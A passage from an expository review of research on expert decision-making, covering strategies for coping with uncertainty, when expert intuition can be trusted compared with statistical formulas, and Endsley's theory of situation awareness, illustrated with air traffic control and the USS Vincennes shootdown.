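People can combine these strategies. Lipshitz and Strauss cite an earlier study of fighter pilots, who assumed the worst when they detected a threat but could not identify it, because an unfamiliar threat was probably new and more dangerous. When they were unsure whether there was a threat at all, they assumed there was none, because avoiding a possible threat would expose them to known ones. Even then, they might speed up a little to be safe.

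The officers' choice of strategy depended on the kind of doubt they had. The table shows the number of times they used each one.

| Source of doubt | Reduce | Assume | Weigh | Forestall | Suppress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little information | 7 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 36 |
| Poor understanding of the situation | 20 | 13 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 54 |
| Options that seemed equally good or bad | 3 | 2 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 32 |
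| Total | 30 | 27 | 23 | 28 | 14 | 122 |

Officers who did not understand the situation mostly tried to reduce their uncertainty, and those torn between options mostly weighed them. The link between missing information and making assumptions was weaker. Officers made assumptions in 33% of the cases where information was missing, but also in 24% of the cases where they did not understand the situation. None put a number on their uncertainty, although the classical model would require it.

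Lipshitz and Strauss suggest that these strategies form a sequence. People first try to recognise the situation. If they can't, they look for more information, and if there is none, they make assumptions. They weigh options only when more than one seems good enough, and suppress their doubts only when nothing else works. The researchers call this a hypothesis because they analysed each pair of doubt and response separately and never observed the sequence.

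The accounts are subject to the usual errors of memory. Suppression is probably more common than the table shows, since an officer writing for an instructor has a reason not to admit ignoring a doubt. Lipshitz and Strauss conclude that people cope with uncertainty "adaptively", but they did not assess whether the strategies worked, and an officer who chooses a suitable strategy can still make a bad assumption.

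### Critiquing the first reading

Marvin Cohen and colleagues developed the recognition/metacognition model to describe how people check an assumption or a first impression. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. The main example in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) comes from an American warship in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared on radar at close range, heading for the ship, and did not answer the radio. The officer in charge of tactics recognised this as an attack, but the aircraft then began to circle.

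According to the model, a person in this position first makes a "quick test" of whether to think further. Thinking further is worthwhile only if the delay is not too risky, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual. All three conditions held here, since the aircraft might have been American. The person then looks for gaps in their first interpretation, evidence that conflicts with it, and assumptions that may be wrong. To fix these flaws, they can collect more data, search their memory, or change an assumption.

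The tactical officer tried to repair the attack story by supposing that the pilot's radar had broken. This would explain the circling and the lack of radar signals, but an attacker without radar seemed unlikely to stop and circle in plain view. The captain tried another story, in which an American pilot with a broken radio was flying the triangular pattern that identified returning friendly aircraft. The pattern did not look much like a triangle. "That pilot was doing a spectacularly lousy job of drawing that triangle," the captain decided. Both stories required a broken device, but the captain's was easier to believe. He held fire but kept his weapons ready, and his story turned out to be correct.

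Cohen and colleagues compare explaining away evidence to stretching a spring. Each excuse stretches the spring further, until it snaps back and all the evidence the person had explained away counts against the story again. This would distinguish healthy persistence from fixation, in which the spring never snaps back. But the model gives no way to calculate how far the spring should stretch.

The model came from interviews, but the researchers also built a training course on it and tested the course. In one exercise, officers are told that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be wrong, and they have to explain how that could be, given the evidence. The exercise resembles the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. In earlier experiments by other psychologists, people became less overconfident when they had to look for reasons they might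 be wrong.

In the first test, 40 naval officers took 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed problems in their jobs. The trained officers improved on every critical-thinking skill the researchers measured, though some of the gains were not statistically significant. In the second test, 35 officers had four hours of training over two sessions and improved significantly on all the skills. This test had no control group, so practice with the simulator may explain some of the gains.

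These experiments are better evidence that officers can learn to criticise their first interpretation of a situation than that experts do so naturally. The researchers paused each exercise and asked the officers for conflicting evidence and other explanations. They asked the same questions before the training, so the questions alone can't account for the improvement. But in a real incident, an officer would have to notice without being asked that it was time to think again.

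### When is an explanation good enough?

In their 2023 paper, Klein and colleagues try to explain when people stop looking for a better story. According to their plausibility transition model, people explain a surprise by building a story, a chain of events that leads from some starting state to the result. They imagine each step and judge whether the known causes would produce it. If not, they feel the gap as mental strain. They may look for more information, doubt the data, add an assumption or expand the story. If the strain becomes too great, they lose faith in the story and try another. They stop when every step seems plausible enough.

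A plausible story can be false. The captain of the USS Vincennes had to judge whether an aircraft approaching his ship was a commercial airliner or a military aircraft about to attack. Neither story fitted all the reports. Klein and colleagues say that he rejected the airliner story because he found its inconsistencies harder to explain away, but the aircraft was an airliner. He chose the wrong explanation even though he had compared the two, as officers would be taught to do under the model for training naval officers.

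This model has the weakest evidence of those described here. Klein and colleagues developed it from 23 accounts in books, newspapers and other published sources, including one of the Air France crash and an explanation of how the Go-playing program AlphaGo works. Klein alone reviewed the cases, imagining himself as the person trying to understand. The researchers predict, among other things, that people stop searching abruptly when the steps of a story "click into place" and that people notice gaps between steps more readily than low probabilities. They do not test these predictions in the paper.

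Experiments on misinformation give some independent support to the broader idea that people find it hard to let go of an explanation. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which false information kept influencing people's judgements even after a correction. In another experiment it describes, people became better at telling true from false when researchers prompted them to consider whether they had been avoiding information that contradicted their beliefs, but simply giving them accurate information did not help. This fits the view that people have to question a frame before new data can change it, although judging whether a claim is true is much simpler than working out why an aircraft is circling a ship.

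## When can expert intuition be trusted?

The fireground researchers described how commanders decided, but they did not score whether the decisions were right. Psychologists in the rival heuristics and biases tradition began by measuring how accurate people's judgments were. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works, and a bias is the systematic error it causes when it doesn't. For example, suppose people are told that Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently at age four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as reading at four. They have answered an easier question, how precocious Julie was, and used that answer for the harder one. But early reading only weakly predicts later grades, so the best guess is closer to the average student's.

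Daniel Kahneman, a founder of this tradition, spent much of his career running such experiments. He and Klein then worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and published the result in 2009 in a paper subtitled "A Failure to Disagree".

### Formulas against clinicians

Kahneman's doubts about experts go back to his service in the Israeli army in 1955, when he assessed candidates for officer training. After the field tests and an interview, he felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do in combat. Results from the training school showed the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about individual candidates as before. He called this unfounded confidence the illusion of validity.

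In the same year he read a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had reviewed about 20 comparisons between simple statistical formulas and human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. Both predicted outcomes such as academic success, violence and relapse into crime. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that a formula can even be more accurate than the person it imitates. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that weighted the 11 scores in a profile to match that person's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses. For 25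 of the 29 psychologists, the formula agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. When Goldberg calculated the weights from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the formulas still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

The table shows how strongly each set of ratings correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with diagnosis |
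|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average formula imitating a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Mean rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best weighting of the scores, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The imitating formulas won because they were consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, which can only lower accuracy. Goldberg separated this effect from the others with what researchers call the lens model equation:

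accuracy = match × predictability × consistency + remainder

Predictability is the accuracy of the best possible weighting of the scores. Match is how closely predictions from the psychologist's weights agree with those from the best weights. Consistency is how well a fixed set of weights reproduces the psychologist's own ratings. The remainder covers anything useful that the psychologist noticed but a weighted sum can't capture. For the average psychologist, the product of the first three was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the remainder raised this to 0.28. A formula that imitates the psychologist loses the remainder, but its consistency is 1, so its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31.

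Kahneman and Klein conclude from this result that inconsistency substantially damages human judgement. Goldberg's figures suggest that other problems mattered more. A perfectly consistent psychologist would still have reached only 0.31, while the best possible weighting of these scores would have reached 0.46. The psychologists never met the patients, so we can't tell from this experiment how much an interview would have helped.

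Larger reviews have also found that formulas imitating people's judgements are more accurate than the people themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for the formulas. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that the formulas did better, especially where there was an objective standard of accuracy. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that even formulas giving every cue the same weight can predict better than clinicians' intuition.

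*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of experts with formulas. It reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in only 8, but there was no difference in the other 65, nearly half of the total.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

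Kahneman and Klein accept these results but reject the conclusion that experts are inept. The tasks in Grove's review were mostly noisy or highly complex, and the formulas were often wrong too. None of the studies showed clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula had found. They also agree with Herbert Simon that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue brings to mind stored information that supplies the answer. Intuition therefore requires something to recognise and a chance to have learned it.

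Expert intuition depends on recognising cues, so one condition for trusting it is a high-validity environment, where observable cues are stably related to later events or to the results of actions. A burning building probably gives signs that it is about to collapse, even if the commander who senses them can't say what they are. Share prices lack such cues, because if public information could predict a rise, traders would already have acted on it and pushed the price up. Even thirty years of watching the market therefore can't teach someone to recognise them. Some traders will still do well by chance, and they are likely to mistake their luck for skill.

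An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the cards and the betting contain information about which bets are favourable. If she can find even-money bets that win 60% of the time, she has less than a 2% chance of being behind after a hundred bets of the same size. The uncertainty still makes poker harder to learn, because one lost hand is poor evidence that the bet was bad.

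Valid cues are useless to a person who hasn't learned them, so skill also requires prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, compare weather forecasters with clinical psychologists. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out within a day whether it rained, and repeats this for years. A clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was correct. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people who are 90% confident in their predictions are typically right about 70% of the time.

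The amount of practice needed varies. Children can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of examples. The usual estimate for mastery in fields such as chess is 10,000 hours, although some players have become grandmasters in 3,000. People stop improving when their practice no longer challenges them, however many hours they put in.

### Wicked environments

In the early twentieth century, a New York physician infected his patients with typhoid by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. He was known for spotting the disease before other signs of it appeared, because he predicted which patients would develop it and was right again and again.

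The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses this case to illustrate what he calls a wicked environment, in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. The physician had plenty of practice and saw quick, clear results, but he learned something false because his own actions produced the results that seemed to confirm his judgement. Feedback must therefore be accurate as well as quick and clear.

Feedback can also mislead when it is one-sided. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers see how the people they hire turn out, but not how the people they reject would have done. A manager who hires only graduates of famous universities, and finds that most do well, has learned nothing about whether the university matters. Similarly, shopkeepers know exactly how much customers wanted if stock is left over, but if it sells out they know only that customers wanted at least the amount in stock. In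 an experiment Larrick and Feiler describe, people in this position came to underestimate demand, even though they were trained in the principles of stock management and had incentives to be accurate.

### Fractionated expertise

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which research had found real expertise, including livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters. He also listed professions whose experienced members performed poorly, including stockbrokers, court judges, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some of a profession's tasks but little or none at others. They believe it is the rule in professional life.

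Auditors, for example, may be good at judging "hard" figures such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at detecting signs of fraud. (The evidence cited is a private communication from Shanteau.) Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at valuing a company but not at predicting its share price. Larrick and Feiler explain that other analysts can value the company too, so the price already reflects their shared knowledge, and what remains is close to random. Similarly, in American football, every team's scouts can judge college players much better than a novice could, but no team reliably outdoes the others.

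Klein was thinking of experts who meet an unfamiliar version of their usual job, as the fire chiefs did at the oil pumping station. He considers noticing that a case is abnormal a mark of expertise. Kahneman was thinking of professionals who use knowledge gained in one task to answer a different question without noticing the change. For example, an intelligence analyst may become confident after getting ample feedback on short-term judgements about a conflict, then carry that confidence over to long-term forecasts, for which feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

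### Why confidence is a poor guide

A mistaken intuition can feel the same as a skilled one. For example, suppose someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat's price is $1 higher than the ball's. The ball must cost 5 cents, but the price that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT gave the intuitive answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

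According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent information is rather than on its quality. Several reports from one unreliable source can therefore inspire too much confidence because they match perfectly. A newsletter from the Brunswik Society (2022) gives the example of a resident estimating the average temperature across a US state. Nearby thermometers show similar readings, which makes the resident more confident, although the readings are weak evidence about the rest of the state. People can become overconfident in the same way when they stop looking for an explanation once a story seems to fit.

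The experts Klein studies seem less prone to overconfidence. Engineers and weather forecasters typically refuse to judge matters outside their field and can name someone who knows more. Kahneman and Klein suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes teach people where their skill ends. If so, experts' confidence is most informative in the settings where their intuition is most skilled. An outsider can't tell how much that confidence means without learning about the setting. Kahneman and Klein advise asking how valid the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

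### When algorithms do better

Kahneman and Klein describe two conditions under which algorithms significantly outperform people. When validity is low, statistical analysis can detect weak cues that people miss, and the algorithm applies them consistently. Few borrowers default, and the signs are faint, so lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgement with formulas. Kahneman and Klein consider the resulting decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. When validity is very high, people know what to do and fail only through occasional lapses of attention, which machines avoid. Their example is automatic trains at airports. Firefighting presumably falls between these extremes.

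Algorithms also have demanding requirements: confidence in the list of variables, a reliable measure of success, many similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. These would be hard to meet when commanding a fire response, where even the goals shift within minutes.

Both authors say that people must supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement, continuously monitoring its performance and whether its environment has changed. They warn that this is difficult because people tend to become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions. Their evidence also suggests that a supervisor who overrules a formula whenever a case feels wrong brings back the inconsistency that the formula removed. In a low-validity setting, it would be safer to monitor the formula's record over many cases than to second-guess single decisions.

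### Tests and criticisms

The 2009 paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment testing whether the two conditions predict who will be skilled. Karelaia and Hogarth had already analysed relevant data. They measured people's performance as match times consistency, which leaves out the predictability of the task itself. If people learn badly when cues are weak, this measure should be lower in less predictable settings. It was lower in field studies, where predictability and performance had a correlation of 0.35. In laboratory studies, predictability was unrelated to either match or consistency. This may be because most laboratory tasks had only two or three cues, while every field study had more. The field result supports the two-condition account, but it comes from only 45 settings.

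Their results on feedback are less favourable. Practice improved performance, but telling people the outcome of each judgement gave no detectable extra benefit. Explaining how the cues related to the outcome did help. Experts were no more accurate than novices overall, although they applied their own rules more consistently once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. The learning experiments averaged about a hundred trials, which is very little practice compared with a career, but they suggest that quick and clear outcomes may not be enough without an explanation of what produced them.

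Baseball scouts are another difficulty for the account. Kahneman and Klein write that sufficiently talented people will eventually develop skill if the environment offers valid cues and good feedback. Yet they also describe scouts who had ample opportunity to learn but ignored important variables and paid too much attention to players' looks. One could answer that the scouts' feedback was poor, because they wait years to see how a young player turns out. But if one can always find fault with the feedback after experts fail, the account is hard to refute.

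Larrick and Feiler add a source of skill that the two conditions leave out, which is knowledge that other people have already tested. A medical student doesn't have to discover treatments by trial and error, because textbooks draw on thousands of earlier studies. People can therefore become skilled even in settings where their own feedback would have taught them little. But if nobody has tested the knowledge, a profession can pass on its mistakes just as efficiently, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries.

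Commoncog, a website on business expertise, raises a practitioner's criticism about fields in which every case is different. A software engineer estimating how long a new feature will take must consider the state of the code, the difficulty of the feature and how clearly people understand the problem. These factors combine differently each time, so lessons from one project may not apply to the next. Even if the feedback is accurate, and the environment therefore not wicked in Hogarth's sense, the engineer has few similar cases to learn from.

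### What Kahneman and Klein left unsettled

To apply the account, someone has to judge an environment's validity before trusting the expert, which Kahneman and Klein admit is not always easy. They call long-term political forecasting practically impossible largely because Philip Tetlock found that experts did it no better than untrained newspaper readers. But nobody knew this until Tetlock had collected years of forecasts. Kahneman and Klein also infer low validity from the experts' failure, so using low validity to explain that failure would be circular. Researchers can use the lens model to measure validity independently, as the accuracy of the best possible formula for predicting outcomes from cues. They need a list of cues and a record of outcomes to calculate it, and a low figure may mean only that they left out the cues that experts use.

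The two traditions also define experts differently. NDM researchers usually rely on the opinion of colleagues, who might say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain. Researchers on heuristics and biases compare the expert with the best formula. An experienced clinician can therefore do better than every novice, and be an expert by the first definition, but still do worse than a formula. Larrick and Feiler require superior performance that the person can reproduce, since an astrologer can reason fluently and win the respect of other astrologers without being able to predict anything. This test is stricter than reputation but difficult to apply to fire commanders, because no two incidents are the same.

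Kahneman and Klein agree that most everyday intuitions are sound but have different "hunches" about how common the exceptions are. This difference affects their practical advice. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, a business journal, Klein thought that major corporate decisions, such as entering a new market, have enough structure for executives' intuitions to be worth hearing, though executives should always examine them. Kahneman was more wary of intuition about nearly unique problems. He wanted checklists most where validity is low, to restrain overconfidence. Klein preferred them for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, because judging whether an item applies in an ambiguous situation takes expertise.

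Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about when to consult intuition. Kahneman would wait until the information has been collected, because an early number distorts later estimates. In one type of experiment, one group says whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, another group answers the same question about $30,000, and both then estimate the price. The two groups' estimates can differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two numbers. Klein replied that methods for preventing errors can also prevent insights, and that a quick first impression helps people decide which information to look for. Neither cited a study in which experts tried both approaches.

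## What is situation awareness, and how is it gained and lost?

An expert with well-founded intuition will still decide badly if she is wrong about what is happening. The captain in the basement fire knew how to fight the fire he thought he had, but he didn't know that the fire was below him. Endsley's theory of situation awareness (SA) explains how people come to know the state of a changing situation and how they lose track of it.

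### The three levels

The three parts of Endsley's definition are also the levels of SA: perception (Level 1), comprehension (Level 2) and projection (Level 3). Her full definition limits SA to elements "within a volume of time and space". The elements depend on the job. A driver needs to know where other vehicles are and how they are moving, while someone running an automated factory needs to know which machines are idle and where parts are piling up. The "volume" covers whatever matters to the task, so it grows and shrinks as the task changes.

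Suppose an air traffic controller is monitoring two aircraft 40 nautical miles apart at the same altitude, each flying at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour) directly towards the other. At Level 1, she reads the position, altitude, speed and heading of each aircraft from her display, and none of these readings is unusual by itself.

At Level 2, she relates the readings to each other and to her goal of keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The aircraft are still well over the minimum distance apart, but she understands that they are on the same line, at the same height, flying in opposite directions.

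At Level 3, projection, she works out what will happen and when, which gives her a deadline that the other levels don't. The aircraft are closing at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, so they will meet in 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5 minutes. They will break the 5-mile limit after 35 ÷ 16 = 2.2 minutes, or about 131 seconds. If one of them can descend at 1,500 feet a minute, it needs 40 seconds to get 1,000 feet below the other, so it must start down within about 90 seconds. She has to speak sooner than that because the pilot will take time to respond.

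A trainee might read the display as accurately as an experienced person and still miss the problem. According to Endsley, novices can match experienced people at Level 1 but be much worse at combining the information they perceive.

The levels build on one another, but people don't always work through them in order. Once the controller has projected a conflict, she knows which two aircraft to look at again. SA also takes time to build, because a single glance at a display may not show how things are changing.

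### Limited attention and memory

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) describes attention and working memory as critical limits on SA. People use working memory to hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a short time. Her chapter in Gilson and colleagues' book explains how these limits operate.

People register some simple properties of a scene, such as colour, movement and how close together things are, before they focus on anything. Whatever stands out then gets their attention. They can attend to only a few things at once, so in a complex job they sample, checking one source of information and then the next. Each reading gets older until they check that source again. They also misjudge how often things change, forget what they have already checked and favour what they see over what they hear.

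Martin Fracker, a US Air Force researcher, found that pilots divided their limited attention among elements according to how much each contributed to success in the task. If the total amount of attention is fixed, a display that improves awareness of one thing may reduce awareness of another. Endsley therefore advises designers to test how a new display affects a person's SA as a whole.

Working memory limits situation awareness mainly at the higher levels. To predict a conflict by calculation, the controller has to keep in mind the aircraft's current positions, the rule for working out their future ones, the results, and the instructions she might give. She has only one pair of aircraft to consider in the example, but with 12 aircraft she would have 66 pairs.

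Moderate stress can help by increasing attention to what matters most, but severe stress narrows attention too far. In 1972, the crew of an L-1011 airliner were so absorbed in a problem with the nose landing gear indicator that they did not notice the aircraft descending, although the altitude was there to read. It crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 99 people by Endsley's count. Endsley points out that people whose attention has narrowed this way are often sure they are attending to the most important thing, but they cannot know this without checking the others.

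### What experience adds

Endsley explains that experts can cope with 66 pairs of aircraft because they rely heavily on long-term memory. She uses several terms for what they store there. A schema is a general structure of knowledge that organises new information. A mental model is a complex schema of how a particular system works and behaves. A script is a sequence of actions that suits a certain kind of situation. A person also has a situation model, which represents the current state of the system and which Endsley equates with SA. A controller's mental model of air traffic may change little in a year, but her situation model changes every few seconds.

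To explain how mental models develop, Endsley draws on a 1986 book by the computer scientist John Holland and three colleagues. They describe a mental model as having two functions. One function, *P*, sorts things in the world into the model's categories. The other, *T′*, predicts how things in those categories will change. If *s* is the present state of the world and *M* is the way the world really changes, a perfect model would satisfy

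*T′*(*P*(*s*)) = *P*(*M*(*s*))

On the left, the person categorises the present and predicts from it. On the right, the person waits and categorises what actually happens. When the prediction and the outcome differ, the person can improve how they categorise or how they predict. For example, a trainee controller who expects every jet to climb at the same rate will be wrong about heavily loaded ones. She can add a category for them, or she can learn how a jet's climb changes with altitude.

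The categories leave out most of the detail, so a person can recognise a new situation even if it differs from earlier ones. The model also supplies default values for anything the person has not observed. Uncertainty can arise in either function. The controller may be unsure what kind of aircraft she is looking at, or she may know what it is but be unsure what it will do.

If the situation matches a familiar pattern, the expert reaches comprehension and projection almost at once, with little load on working memory. Endsley found in an earlier study that expert fighter pilots could retrieve information about their situation from long-term memory, which supports this account. A novice, or an expert in an unfamiliar situation, has to work out both comprehension and projection step by step.

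These shortcuts also cause errors. A default value may be wrong in a particular case. Habit can also take over, as when a driver who meant to stop at a shop passes its sign and drives straight home. She may well have seen the sign, but because she was driving by routine, it did not remind her of the errand. Endsley wrote in the chapter that researchers needed more data on how much SA people have when they act automatically.

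### Goals and surprises

Two kinds of processing alternately direct a person's attention. In one, goal-driven processing, the person's goal determines what to look for. For example, a fighter pilot who intends to shoot down an enemy aircraft recalls a mental model of firing missiles, which directs attention to the two aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the range of the selected weapon and the current chance of a hit.

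In data-driven processing, something in the environment changes the goal. If another threat appears, the pilot may abandon the attack, switch to a model for assessing threats and try to work out whether the new aircraft is attacking or defending. If its behavior fits a known tactic, the pilot may also remember the standard counter.

A pilot has to focus on the current goal without missing new threats, but would never complete an attack by reacting to everything new. The Everglades crew focused too narrowly. Everyone was attending to a minor goal, and no signal was strong enough to redirect their attention.

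Mental models also create expectations about what should and should not happen. An unexpected event, or the absence of an expected one, is the main sign that a person's SA is wrong. Endsley says the person can respond by switching to another mental model, revising the present one, or accepting that the situation has changed and adjusting their goals and plans. She says people commonly keep revising a model they should have dropped. A wrong model is hard for the person to detect because they use it to interpret the evidence against it. This is close to what Sieck and colleagues call fixation.

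### Awareness, decision and performance

Endsley separates what people know from what they decide, and both from how well things turn out. Good SA makes a good result more likely but does not guarantee it. The controller may understand the conflict perfectly but choose a turn that creates another one. She may choose the right instruction, but the pilot may mishear it. Or she may not notice the conflict, and one of the pilots may resolve it by chance by turning to avoid a storm.

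In an experiment published in 1990, Endsley found that SA was related to performance only among people with the technical and operational ability to use it. People with poor SA did not necessarily perform badly, provided they realised they had lost track and acted more cautiously. Knowing the limits of one's own SA therefore has some value even before one can improve it.

This separation helps in choosing a remedy. A better display might help a pilot who misunderstood the situation, but it would make no difference to one who understood it and did not know what to do. Training might help that pilot. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept for practical use and discusses the distinction between SA and choice or action.

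The separation also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can attribute a good result after poor SA to luck and a bad result after good SA to the decision. To avoid this, they need to measure SA without looking at the outcome, for instance by freezing a simulation and asking people what is going on.

### How awareness fails

Endsley sorts SA errors by the level at which they occur. The categories below come from a table, *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*, in a study that applied them to 200 cases in anaesthesia and critical care. The examples continue the air traffic controller case.

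| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Data not available | One aircraft's altitude is missing from the display |
| | Data hard to detect or tell apart | Two labels overlap on the screen |
| | Failure to monitor or observe data | The controller is busy with another aircraft |
| | Misperception | She reads 33,000 feet as 38,000 |
| | Memory loss | She forgets an altitude that she checked earlier |
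| 2. Comprehension | No mental model, or an incomplete one | A trainee does not see that the two tracks conflict |
| | Wrong mental model | She takes one aircraft for a different flight that is due to turn off |
| | Over-reliance on default values | She assumes that a flight is following its usual route |
| 3. Projection | No mental model, or an incomplete one | She cannot tell how soon a loaded jet will reach its new altitude |
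| | Over-projection of current trends | She assumes that a descent will continue at the same rate |

Over-projection can be dangerous even when everything else is right. Suppose one aircraft is 3,000 feet above another and descending at 2,000 feet a minute, and their paths will cross in 2.5 minutes. If the descent continues at that rate, the upper aircraft will pass safely, 2,000 feet below the other. If its pilot immediately eases the descent to 1,200 feet a minute, it will descend only 3,000 feet, and both aircraft will be at the same altitude when their paths cross.

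Endsley applied the taxonomy to investigators' reports on accidents involving major airlines between 1989 and 1992. According to slides by SA Technologies, the company she founded, problems with SA were a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error. In the same slides she cites a 1991 review of 175 military aviation mishaps by other researchers, in which SA was the leading causal factor. In 1996 Jones and Endsley, in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, classified errors in a database of incidents that pilots and controllers had reported voluntarily. The two studies gave similar results:

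| Level of error | Airline accidents (32 errors) | Voluntary incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | 23 (72%) | 76.3% |
| 2. Comprehension | 7 (22%) | 20.3% |
| 3. Projection | 2 (6%) | 3.4% |

Failure to monitor or observe available data was the most common single type of error in the incident reports, at about 35% of all errors. This suggests that designers and trainers could prevent many errors by helping people notice the information they have.

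The researchers found the incident reports by searching the database for "situational awareness", so the reports can't be used to estimate how common SA errors are among incidents in general. They also had to infer from written accounts what people had known, and missed information is easier to establish afterwards than a poor projection. An investigator can show that an instrument displayed the altitude and that nobody mentioned it, but a wrong guess about the next two minutes may go unrecorded. The results may therefore overstate the share of errors at the lower levels.

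The taxonomy is also broad. Its first category includes cases where the system never provided the information, which most people would call an equipment fault. This breadth makes a high percentage of accidents with SA errors less surprising, and critics dispute whether the term explains an accident or only labels it.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military shared with civilian airlines. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

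The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the data the ship had recorded. The airliner had climbed steadily along a commercial air route, transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew had identified it as an F-14 fighter, and some had reported that it was descending towards the ship. The airliner had not answered repeated radio warnings. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark, but the reports that followed described an attacker.

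The false identification apparently began when one of the crew picked up a military code. According to the inquiry, the operator had left the equipment aimed at the airfield after the airliner had flown away, and received the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The large displays in front of the captain did not show the airliner's altitude, so the crew had to read successive values on smaller screens and work out whether it was climbing. The inquiry concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack may have played a major part.

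In Endsley's terms, the crew made errors at all three levels. They attributed another aircraft's signal to the airliner and misperceived the airliner's change in altitude. They then understood the aircraft as hostile and projected an attack. Endsley blames the confusing identification signals and the lack of direct information about changes in altitude. She argues that the error was in the crew's SA, not in their decision rule, which was to warn off a hostile aircraft and shoot it down if it ignored the warning. On her reading, training the captain to decide better whether to fire would not have helped, because he would still have misunderstood the situation.

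Her account of the errors is convincing, but the case is difficult to code by level. The original error was one of perception if the crew misread the altitude and then inferred an attack, but one of comprehension if a wrong mental model led them to expect an attack and therefore misread the altitude. The inquiry's explanation of the altitude reports favours the second order, and Endsley's theory allows for it, since mental models direct perception. Researchers who count errors by level have to choose between these descriptions, and often can't tell from a written report which is right.

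It is also less clear that the decision was sound. The captain could not be certain what the aircraft was, and he had to decide how certain he needed to be. If the cruiser that two Iranian fighters circled that same year had fired, the worst mistake would have been killing pilots who were only harassing the ships. A captain who might be aiming at an airliner should require a much higher probability of attack before firing. That threshold is part of the decision rule and does not come from better SA. But the captain had only minutes, and the probability would have seemed high given the reports he was receiving. The inquiry did not hold him culpable.

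### Awareness in teams

The captain of the Vincennes didn't see most of the data himself and depended on what other people perceived and chose to tell him. In Gilson and colleagues' book, Endsley defines team SA as the degree to which every member has the SA that their responsibilities require.

By this definition, team members do not all need to know everything. But they do need some of the same information, and much of their coordination consists of exchanging it, by talking or by looking at the same display. If two people need the same fact, both must know it. If the radar operator knows that an aircraft is climbing but the captain believes it is descending, the crew has poor team SA, even if the operator's own SA is good.

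A crew can share a picture of the situation that is wrong. Its members may all agree that an approaching aircraft is a fighter when it is not. Their agreement may even make the mistake harder to find if each takes the others' belief as independent confirmation.

### How the frameworks fit together

Endsley's chapter quotes Klein's list of four things a theory of SA should explain: attention to critical cues, expectations about the future, the choice of goals and the link to typical actions. A commander in the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model gains the same four things by recognising a situation.

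Recognition in the RPD model is therefore close to Endsley's comprehension, and the expectations that come with it are close to projection. When the captain in the plastics factory expected the smoke to turn white within a minute, he was projecting. Mental simulation is also projection, but of what will happen if the commander takes a certain action.

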